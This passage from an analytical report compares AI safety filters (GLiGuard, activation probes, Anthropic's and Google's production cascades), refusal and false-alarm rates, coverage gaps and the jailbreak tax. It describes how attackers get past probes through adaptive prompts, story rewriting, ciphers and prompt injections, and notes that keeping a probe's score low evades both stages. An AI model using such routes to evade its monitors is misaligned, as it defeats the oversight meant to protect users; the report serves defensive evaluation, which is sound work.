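| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 |
| PolyGuard | 7 billion | 89.4 | 69.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 |

GLiGuard comes close to the best of the larger models, and size clearly isn't the main reason the others' scores differ. However, these scores are averages over public benchmarks and don't measure how many attacks each model would catch at a fixed, low false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

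For a first stage, the kinds of mistakes matter more than average performance. Zaratiana and colleagues found, in a sample of GLiGuard's errors, that it reacted to alarming words in harmless sentences, for example by flagging a question about charging people for a newsletter as criminal. A second stage could correct these false alarms, but it would never receive the harmful requests that GLiGuard missed inside long stories and role-play, which are standard jailbreak techniques. GLiGuard also marks a response as safe whenever it detects a refusal, so a harmful answer that opens with a false refusal could get through.

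GLiGuard is much faster than the larger models, though its size is only part of the reason. On a text of 64 tokens, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426 and the 4-billion-parameter version took 421. The far larger ShieldGemma took only 85. Zaratiana and colleagues explain that ShieldGemma gives a one-word verdict, while Qwen3Guard writes several lines. A developer could therefore gain much of the speed by shortening a larger classifier's verdict. On texts of 1,024 tokens, GLiGuard was less than 7 times as fast as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, down from about 16 times at 64 tokens.

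Checking a response repeatedly would reduce the advantage further. In GLiGuard, the internal state at each token depends on the whole text, including what comes later. This helps it judge a finished text, but each new batch of the response changes all the earlier states, so it cannot reuse them, as a classifier with prompt caching can. In the example above, it would have to process 22,750 tokens, while a classifier with caching would process 2,500. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, GLiGuard would need about 1/27 as much computation as an 8-billion-parameter classifier to read the exchange once, but about a third as much for all ten checks. Checking every 250 tokens would reduce the total it processes to 4,750 tokens and restore most of the advantage, but up to 250 tokens of a harmful answer could then reach the user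 between checks.

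## Linear probes: reading the exchange from the model's own activations

The first stage of the cascade uses about three quarters of its compute because a separate model has to process every conversation. The guarded model has already processed those conversations to answer them. A linear probe reuses that work by computing a harm score as a weighted sum of activations from the guarded model at each token. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe, and the resulting system uses about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade.

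### Why the activations depend on the whole exchange

A language model processes text in layers, and at each token every layer passes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, to the next. The layers also use stored results from earlier tokens, so the activations at the hundredth token of a response depend on the prompt and the 99 response tokens before it. A probe computes a score from these activations to estimate $P(\text{harm}\mid x, y_{\le t})$, the probability of harm given the prompt and the response so far. A probe on the response is therefore an exchange classifier that doesn't need to process the prompt separately.

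Reading the model's activations could help detect disguised answers, as it did in the cipher experiments by Youstra and colleagues, because the activations should contain some trace of the real meaning even when a small text classifier cannot follow the code. But a linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations, so it can extract only some kinds of information, and it has to learn from its training examples which traces matter.

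A probe works only with the model it was built for. Developers have to train a new one when they replace the guarded model, and an outside company that receives only text cannot run one.

### The score and the 16-token average

Let $\psi_t$ be the activations at token $t$, joined into one long list across all layers. The probe computes

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t),$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the score $z_t$ into a probability. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, and negative scores mean "probably harmless".

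Single tokens can produce misleading scores, so Cunningham and colleagues average each score with the 15 before it:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose the name of a poison scores 12 in a history essay and the 15 tokens before it score −4 each. The average over these 16 tokens is −3, so the essay continues. Instructions for making the poison should produce high scores over many tokens and raise the average. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results with windows of about 16 tokens. Much shorter or much longer windows let more attacks through.

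In use, an exponential moving average replaces this average. It mixes each new score with the previous average, so the system has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

### Two exchanges with the same opening

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. For example, two responses about a chemical accident might open with the same harmless history. Response A then explains how to make the chemical and is labeled "harmful", while response B describes the court case that followed and is labeled "harmless".

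Ordinary cross-entropy training compares every token's score with the label of its exchange. On the shared opening, the two labels conflict, and the combined loss $-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$ is lowest at $p=0.5$. The probe therefore learns to give a harmless passage a 50% chance of being harmful. That forecast matches this pair, where one of the two exchanges turns harmful, but it is far too high for ordinary traffic, where almost no such openings lead to harmful content.

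Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=16}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=16}^{T}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

Here $y$ is the label of the exchange, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. They set $\tau=1$.

The effect is visible in a simplified example where each response has only two positions, the opening and the continuation. The probe already scores A's continuation at 4 and B's at −4. The table gives the total loss over both responses for two possible scores on the opening.

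| Score on the shared opening | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (50% harmful) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −4 (2% harmful) | 2.04 | 0.04 |

With equal weights, the probe does better by rating the opening 50% harmful than by rating it harmless, but with softmax weights, rating it harmless is much better. An opening rated harmless gets only about 1/3,000 of the weight in exchange A, so A's "harmful" label barely affects it. In B, any high score would get most of the weight and a large penalty. This suits a streaming filter, where one false alarm can ruin a harmless response.

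The loss for the 2025 classifiers used the highest score so far as the prediction at each token, and it would still compare A's harmless opening with the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues tried this loss on their probe, with and without the gradual phase-in, and both versions let more attacks through than softmax weighting with smoothing.

*TRACE* (2026) takes another approach, in which each token adds a risk $q_t$ to a running total:

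$$R_t = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-q_i).$$

Training compares only the final total with the label, so a harmful exchange can have a low-risk opening without penalty. But the total can never fall, so small errors accumulate. A constant risk of 0.1% per token would bring the total to 63% after 1,000 tokens. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trains a detector on complete texts and then applies it to partial responses. This avoids misleading labels on openings, but the detector is never trained on unfinished text.

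### What a probe costs

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much computation a probe needs with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or $2Ld$ operations per token for a model with $L$ layers and $d$ activations per layer. They give $L=46$ and $d=4{,}096$, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

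These dimensions appear to be wrong. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 1.416 billion embedding parameters for a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, which implies a width of about 5,400. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog, prints the model's structure with 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The probe would then need

$$2\times 62\times 5{,}376 \approx 667{,}000$$

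operations per token. The classifier still needs about 12,000 times as many, so the correction does not change the conclusion.

Even a much larger probe can be fast. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes with 12.6 million parameters running beside a model with 8 billion. The probes took less than a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

### The test on stored attacks

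Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had never been part of the classifiers' training data. The probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4. The text classifiers were the two from the cascade, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of its size. All three judged the exchange, with thresholds that blocked 0.1% of WildChat.

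The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the Haiku one. With activations from every layer, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Results were worse with fewer layers. They were also worse without either the smoothing or the softmax weighting, and worst without both. The probe needed only about a quarter of the available training data, and more data did not improve it.

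The 1.4% may be too low, because an attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after the user had received most of a harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues also cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the test does not cover very long prompts.

The comparison may also favour the probe, because nobody had yet tried to get past it. The red-teamers were probably working against systems with text classifiers, and would have kept refining whatever got past those classifiers.

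### Combining a probe with a text classifier

Averaging two classifiers' scores helps most when the classifiers make different mistakes. If the errors in the two scores have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has $(1+\rho)/2$ times that variance. Averaging therefore removes 5% of the variance at a correlation of 0.9 and 25% at 0.5.

In the stored-attack test, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to report the results, which exaggerates the gains. The exaggeration is probably small for the combination of the probe and Haiku, because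 there was only one weight to choose and equal weighting worked almost as well.

Other studies find that probes and text classifiers have different strengths. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Llama Guard, at similar false-alarm rates of 3.7% and 3.0%. The probe's detection rate was 30.6 percentage points higher on jailbreaks, but the probe caught only 64.7% of ordinary harmful requests, while Llama Guard caught 97.4%.

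McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations with serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model they tested caught 55%, but the probe used about a million times less compute. Adding a language model to the probe improved the results even when the language model was weaker than the probe.

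McKenzie and colleagues used softmax weights to combine the token scores into one verdict per conversation. Cunningham and colleagues used them to weight the training losses instead, so their probe can give a verdict at every token. Their probe came closer to matching a text classifier, perhaps because it used every layer instead of one and was trained and tested on the same subject. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on synthetic conversations and tested it on very different ones. Adding as few as 32 examples from the new setting improved it substantially.

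### The production system

In Anthropic's production system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange as the model responds. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The system then blocks or continues according to a combined score:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe therefore still influences the decision after it escalates an exchange. If the probe scores the exchange 6 and the classifier scores it −4, the combined score is 1.5, which leans toward harmful even though the classifier's score strongly indicates that the exchange is harmless. In the original cascade, the second stage could override the first entirely.

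Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring real conversations without acting on them. The deployment began on 1 December 2025 and lasted a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The production system uses 3.5% as much compute as the two-filter system, compared with 27.8% for the earlier cascade.

The 5.5% escalation rate explains most of this figure. Running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic would come to about 50 on the same scale, and 5.5% of that is 2.75. The rest could be because escalated exchanges are longer than average. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

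In the stored-attack experiment, a similar combination was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. A 100-fold reduction requires escalating only about 1% of exchanges. At the production escalation rate of 5.5%, the reduction is closer to 18-fold.

### Harmless questions about dangerous subjects

The probe flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did, though Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many more. Setting the threshold on WildChat would not prevent this, because chemists and biologists write only a small part of general chat traffic.

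*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines the same problem using pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same material. Probes that separated broad collections of harmful and harmless text well could still fail on these pairs. At its original threshold, a probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. It had apparently learned to recognise dangerous subjects, which is less useful than recognising whether the help itself would be dangerous.

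Alarming words are one likely cause. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that filters based on the highest token score often react to isolated keywords. Its probe requires several passages of an exchange to support a harmful verdict, which improved detection by 35.55% over strong streaming probes at a 1% false-alarm rate. After researchers trained the guarded model to use ciphers, the probe still scored a harmful exchange above a harmless one 98.85% of the time, without being retrained.

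In Anthropic's system, most of the probe's false alarms should lead only to a second check. But the probe also contributes to the final score, so if it tends to score science questions too high, it could still cause some refusals.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also put probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only the prompt, so they are input classifiers in this report's terms. The tests include prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of which are harmless code.

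| Detector | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks hidden in stories missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to classify | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

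The first probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request in a long prompt has almost no effect on the result. The second takes the highest value of a moving average and finds nearly all these attacks, but it has many chances to raise a false alarm over a million tokens. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe, which uses a small neural network and weighted averages over 10-token windows, avoids most of these errors.

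In use, the second probe and Anthropic's both apply a moving average and react to its peaks. But Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on a plain average and a single layer, and did not test an all-layer probe, so the result doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's probe. It still suggests that Anthropic's results on exchanges of up to 20,000 tokens may not hold for much longer ones.

Training on long prompts would also have solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. The better design performed about as well when trained only on short prompts.

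Kramár and colleagues combine the probe with Gemini Flash differently from Anthropic. Their system accepts the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the uncertain prompts in between to Flash. This gave a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars overlap. Because a high probe score can block a prompt without review by Flash, the probe's false alarms matter more than in a system that always escalates before blocking.

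### Are internal states harder to manipulate?

According to Anthropic, attackers can trick the model's final output, but find it "much harder to manipulate its internal representations". The post reports no test of this claim, but it is plausible because an outside attacker cannot observe the activations and the model needs to represent a request's meaning to answer it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* likewise argues that attackers cannot easily counter a probe without access to the model's internals.

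A detector's resistance to jailbreaks depends on which internal signal it uses. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares how likely the model is to begin its answer with a refusal and with an agreement. This needs no access to activations and takes little compute, but a successful jailbreak makes the model less likely to refuse, which weakens the signal the detector relies on. A probe that detects dangerous content should be less exposed to this problem.

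Independent tests show that attackers can get past probes. In the Gemini experiments, a language model rewrote harmful requests as stories. The selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%, although the rewriting did not target the probe's score. The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which attackers adjust to the defence.

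*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a sharper drop. A probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts that an adaptive attack had modified. Even the highest score among the 300 was well below the threshold.

These probes judged prompts. A probe that keeps running through the response has more chances to catch an attack. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes on the first few tokens of the response. On Llama, the probe caught every attack of two adaptive kinds, but only 65% of variants that a search selected for their low probe scores. On Mistral, a probe trained for one narrow type of attack caught none of the adaptive variants.

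The attacker in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) had full access to the model and probe, which Anthropic's users do not have. The attacks were prompt injections, meaning instructions hidden in material the model reads. An automatically optimised addition to the prompt reduced the probe's detection rate from 100% to 47.5%, while a separate text classifier's rate fell only from 62.5% to 60%.

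Anthropic's bounty campaign, which found a single high-risk vulnerability, is the closest test of what an outsider can do. But participants attacked the whole system, so the result does not measure how hard the probe alone is to fool.

The tests support combining a probe with a text classifier, because an attack on one may not work on the other. Anthropic's production system gets only part of this benefit, since the text classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe flags. An attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough throughout the response avoids both. Adding a text classifier to the first stage, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, would reduce this risk, but that classifier would have to read all the traffic.

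## Records from deployed systems: refusals, false alarms and coverage

Red-teaming measures how well a filter stops attackers, but the filter can also block other users, and live traffic shows how often this happens. Cunningham and colleagues report this refusal rate for all four systems they red-teamed. The table also includes the original 2025 classifiers, whose figure is the increase in refusals they caused.

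| System | Refusal rate | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 classifiers | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Two-filter system in the later tests | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 360 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 500 |

### Where the 87% drop comes from

In its post about the production system, Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals compared with the original classifiers, from 0.38% of requests to 0.050%. But the two-filter system that Cunningham and colleagues used as their baseline already refused only 0.073%, so 93% of the reduction came before Anthropic included the prompt in a response filter's input. Compared with that baseline, the production system refuses 32% fewer requests and the exchange classifier refuses 48% fewer.

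The original figure is also imprecise, because it is based on about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. If we treat the 19 as a simple count, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.23% and 0.59%, and the drop could be between 78% and 92%.

The final system refuses 120 more requests per million than the exchange classifier alone did, and the cascade refused the fewest, at 0.036%. In the abstract of the conference version of their paper, Cunningham and colleagues present the cascade as the production-grade system and treat probes as something to explore. Moving from the cascade to a probe added about 140 refusals per million requests and cut the compute to an eighth. The probe's false alarms on harmless science questions may explain the increase.

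### How Anthropic measured the rates

For the first three systems in the paper, the rates come from the first week after deployment. The production system's rate comes from its month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The caption of a comparison chart gives the first week for all four systems, but the main text has the exact dates of the shadow deployment.)

The refusal rate measured in a shadow deployment may be lower than the rate in a live one. People often reword a question after a refusal, and each new attempt can add another refusal to the count. In a shadow deployment users don't see the refusals, so they have no reason to try again.

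The systems also ran on different traffic. On WildChat, the two-filter system and the exchange classifier each blocked 1,000 conversations per million, but in production the two-filter system refused 730 requests per million and the exchange classifier refused 380. The exchange classifier may suit Anthropic's customers better, or the customers in its first week may have asked fewer questions about chemistry and biology. Running both systems in shadow mode on the same conversations would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

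### How many refusals are false alarms

Anthropic's post describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused, and doesn't report that anyone sorted the refused ones into harmful and harmless. If $\pi$ is the share of traffic that is harmful, $r$ the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it blocks, the refusal rate is

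$$R = \pi r + (1-\pi) f.$$

If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful and the filter catches 90 of them, then 410 of the 500 refusals are false alarms. Anthropic's description is close to correct if attacks are much rarer than this.

An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate among a few users. If professional chemists and biologists sent 1% of requests and received all 500 refusals, one in 20 of their requests would be refused.

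### What the 2026 models use

Anthropic has kept the two-stage design for newer models and extended it to other subjects. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model's defence against cyberattacks. As before, a probe runs first, and the probe and a text classifier together determine the final decision. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, including attacks from its own automated red-teamers, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools.

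Anthropic describes the two stages without specifying which parts of a conversation the second one reads. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the second stage judges both the input and the output, and that the checks also cover files, search results, stored memories and material from connected tools. A harmless user could therefore trigger the filter with a file that someone else wrote.

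Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has more safeguards. It shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions for a small group of vetted partners. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic (2026) describes classifiers that react to four subjects on Fable 5:

- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
- attempts to train another model on Fable's answers
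- the development of competing language models

Anthropic runs these in addition to the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons that all its recent leading models have.

The cyber defence on Fable 5 combines a text classifier with a probe specific to that model. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5 and Opus 5 are similar, so the probe probably comes first, as it does on Opus 5.

Anthropic tested what Fable's cyber filter would catch on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to build working attacks on a web browser's JavaScript engine. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but it took an average of 27 turns, so the model had often already done some of the work. None of the attempts were disguised. 10a Labs, an outside tester, found that the filter responded to a pattern of activity once enough pieces had appeared, and not only to risky keywords. This is consistent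 with a classifier that rereads the conversation as it grows.

### Handing the question to a weaker model

When one of Fable 5's new classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, the system has Anthropic's latest Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answer instead and tells the user about the switch. Developers who use Fable 5 through its API get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can opt in to the fallback.

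Anthropic was slightly late in being this open about one of the four subjects, AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company at first limited the model's usefulness for such research covertly. Users can't report a false alarm if they don't know that a filter has fired. Within days, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", Anthropic replaced the policy with the same fallback to Opus.

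A fallback costs a harmless user less than a refusal, so the developer can afford to trigger it on weaker evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange is harmful, $L$ the damage that stepping in prevents if it is, and $c$ the cost to the user if it isn't. Stepping in is worthwhile when

$$pL > (1-p)\,c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{c+L}.$$

If $L = 990$ and a needless refusal counts as a loss of 10, the system should refuse at any probability above 1%. If a needless switch to a weaker model counts as a loss of only 1, the threshold for switching is about 0.1%. The weaker model may still help an attacker somewhat, and if switching prevents only half the damage, the threshold is about 0.2%.

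In its launch post, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered a fallback in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't comparable with the refusal rates above, because a session can contain many requests. If 5% of sessions trigger a fallback and each request is equally likely to trigger one, the rate is about 5,100 per million requests for sessions of 10 requests, which is ten times the production system's refusal rate. For sessions of 100 requests, it is about 510 per million, almost the same as the production system's rate.

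The average also hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

Refusal rates can miss the harm from switching a user to a weaker model. With its classifiers and model switching active on Claude.ai, Fable 5 refused 0.49% of acceptable questions on sensitive subjects, the same rate as Opus 4.8. A user whose question goes to the weaker model still gets an answer, so the exchange doesn't count as a refusal, but they may not get the help they were paying for.

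### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

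The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic does not give the number of cases or say whether they included variations an attacker might try next. The figure shows that the classifier stops one known technique, but it is weak evidence about attacks the classifier was not trained to stop. Anthropic also says that US government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

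The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic doesn't say how many. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could already do the same things, blocking those things prevents little damage and, under the rule above, the threshold should be higher. The need to satisfy the government probably mattered more in this case.

Anthropic's post describes classifiers that detect harmful requests as well as harmful outputs. It does not specify whether the new classifier judges requests and outputs together.

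### When the exchange doesn't settle the question

Some of Fable 5's false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this band wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
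| Prohibited | writing ransomware | intends to block all |
| High-risk dual use | breaking into a network to test its security | expects to block |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems | blocks a large fraction |
| Benign | debugging | intends to allow, with some false alarms |

The second category is hard for exchange classifiers. A security consultant with a client's permission and a criminal without it can send the same prompt and receive the same answer. Reading the prompt and answer together doesn't distinguish the two users, because the difference lies in who they are and what the client has authorised. Anthropic therefore offers exemptions to defenders who verify their identity and purpose. Refusing an honest consultant follows Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic may not record it as a false alarm, but the consultant still doesn't get the answer.

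Opus 5's narrower policy allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks searching for them in compiled programs, which is more typical of attackers. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5 and caught nearly as many harmful requests. This suggests that narrowing the policy could prevent some of Fable 5's false alarms without better detection.

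### Narrowing the biology filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so it could release the model before a more precise filter was ready. By August it had consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewritten the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback.

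The earlier filter blocked nearly everything, so a large reduction was easy to achieve. That reduction is evidence of a better classifier only if the new version still catches as many dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate of missed requests. As in the cyber case, Anthropic mentions both requests and outputs but doesn't specify whether the classifier reads them together.

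The August version also sends biology questions to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which is better for users who mean no harm but may protect less. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests of chemical and biological ability, and slightly better on some. Anthropic has other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger in this field, so sending questions to Opus 5 probably still withholds some ability. For biology, both $c$ and $L$ in the rule above have become smaller.

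### Traffic that never reaches the filter

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. According to a disclosure in August 2026, biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million contractor exchanges. At the production system's refusal rate, that much traffic would have led to about 66,500 refusals. Instead there were none, and a log without refusals looks the same whether the traffic was harmless or unchecked. To notice a gap like this, a developer has to compare the number of exchanges the model handled with the number the classifiers scored.

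Some gaps in coverage are intentional. Partners with access to Mythos 5 use the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and verified security professionals can have cyber blocks removed on Opus 5. Protection for this traffic depends on vetting users and reviewing their activity afterwards.

### Attacks that leave no flag

A successful attack that the filter misses never appears among the refusals. Consider two cases in which a filter refuses 500 exchanges per million and reviewers then check every refusal:

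| Per million exchanges | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful exchanges that the filter blocks | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless exchanges that the filter blocks | 410 | 410 |
| Harmful exchanges that the filter misses | 10 | 910 |

The reviewers find 90 real attacks and 410 false alarms in both cases. The filter catches 90% of attacks in the first case and 9% in the second, but the reviewers can't tell from the refusals which case they are in.

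Tests on traffic that a filter has already selected have the same limitation. To compare how Opus 5 and Fable 5 treat searches for vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled conversations that its monitoring probes had picked out. This is a reasonable way to study false alarms, but the sample leaves out any conversation the probes missed.

A developer could check a random sample of the exchanges that the filter let through. In case B, a sample of about 3,300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack. In case A, the sample would have to be about 300,000. Both figures hold only if the reviewer recognises any attack they read, but an answer disguised well enough to pass the classifier may pass the reviewer too.

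## What known jailbreaks still achieve, and what they cost the attacker

A jailbreak that disguises an answer to get it past a filter often makes the answer worse. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. If stronger filters force attackers to use heavier disguises, and heavier disguises make the answers worse, filters reduce harm even when attackers evade them. Early measurements supported this argument, but newer ones show that the most capable models lose much less quality.

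### Where the idea came from

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a jailbreak that reportedly worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, and found that the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Many researchers had counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. Souly and colleagues built a grader that also scores the quality of the answer:

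$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two scores run from 0 to 1. They compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers. A simple search for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and their own grader by 0.01. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that their grader was still one of the two strongest of six.

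A model can score low because it is unwilling or unable to answer well. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, and on GPT-4o answering harmless exam questions. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers. But an attacker who tried all 37 on each question and kept the best answer would have scored at least 0.95 on each of three models with safety training.

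The name comes from Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, who used questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, jailbroke them, and compared their accuracy with that of the original models:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The second accuracy counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered. Across eight jailbreaks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. PAIR, an automated method that Souly and colleagues had ranked among the most effective jailbreaks, removed up to 91% of a model's accuracy on school mathematics. Because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong, grading methods that measure detail, including the rubrics in Anthropic's bounty programme, may overrate what an attacker has obtained.

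### Claude Opus 4 under two disguises

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses under two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without either attack, 32.3% under the first and 49% under the second.

By the formula above, these are losses of 56% and 34%. The questions have four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%. If we count only accuracy above that level, the losses are

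$$\frac{74.2-32.3}{74.2-25}\approx 85\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{74.2-49}{74.2-25}\approx 51\%.$$

With the first disguise, the model did little better than guessing. Cunningham and colleagues were more concerned about the gap between the two results, because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance even less. Since neither disguise depended on the prompt, the figures don't cover riddles or substitute words.

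### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on newer models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) revised this account. The four authors, all at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, mostly from bounty participants and expert red-teamers. They tested Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

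The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the weakest and strongest configurations, with the jailbroken scores averaged over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, normal | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| WMDP (biology relevant to weapons) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
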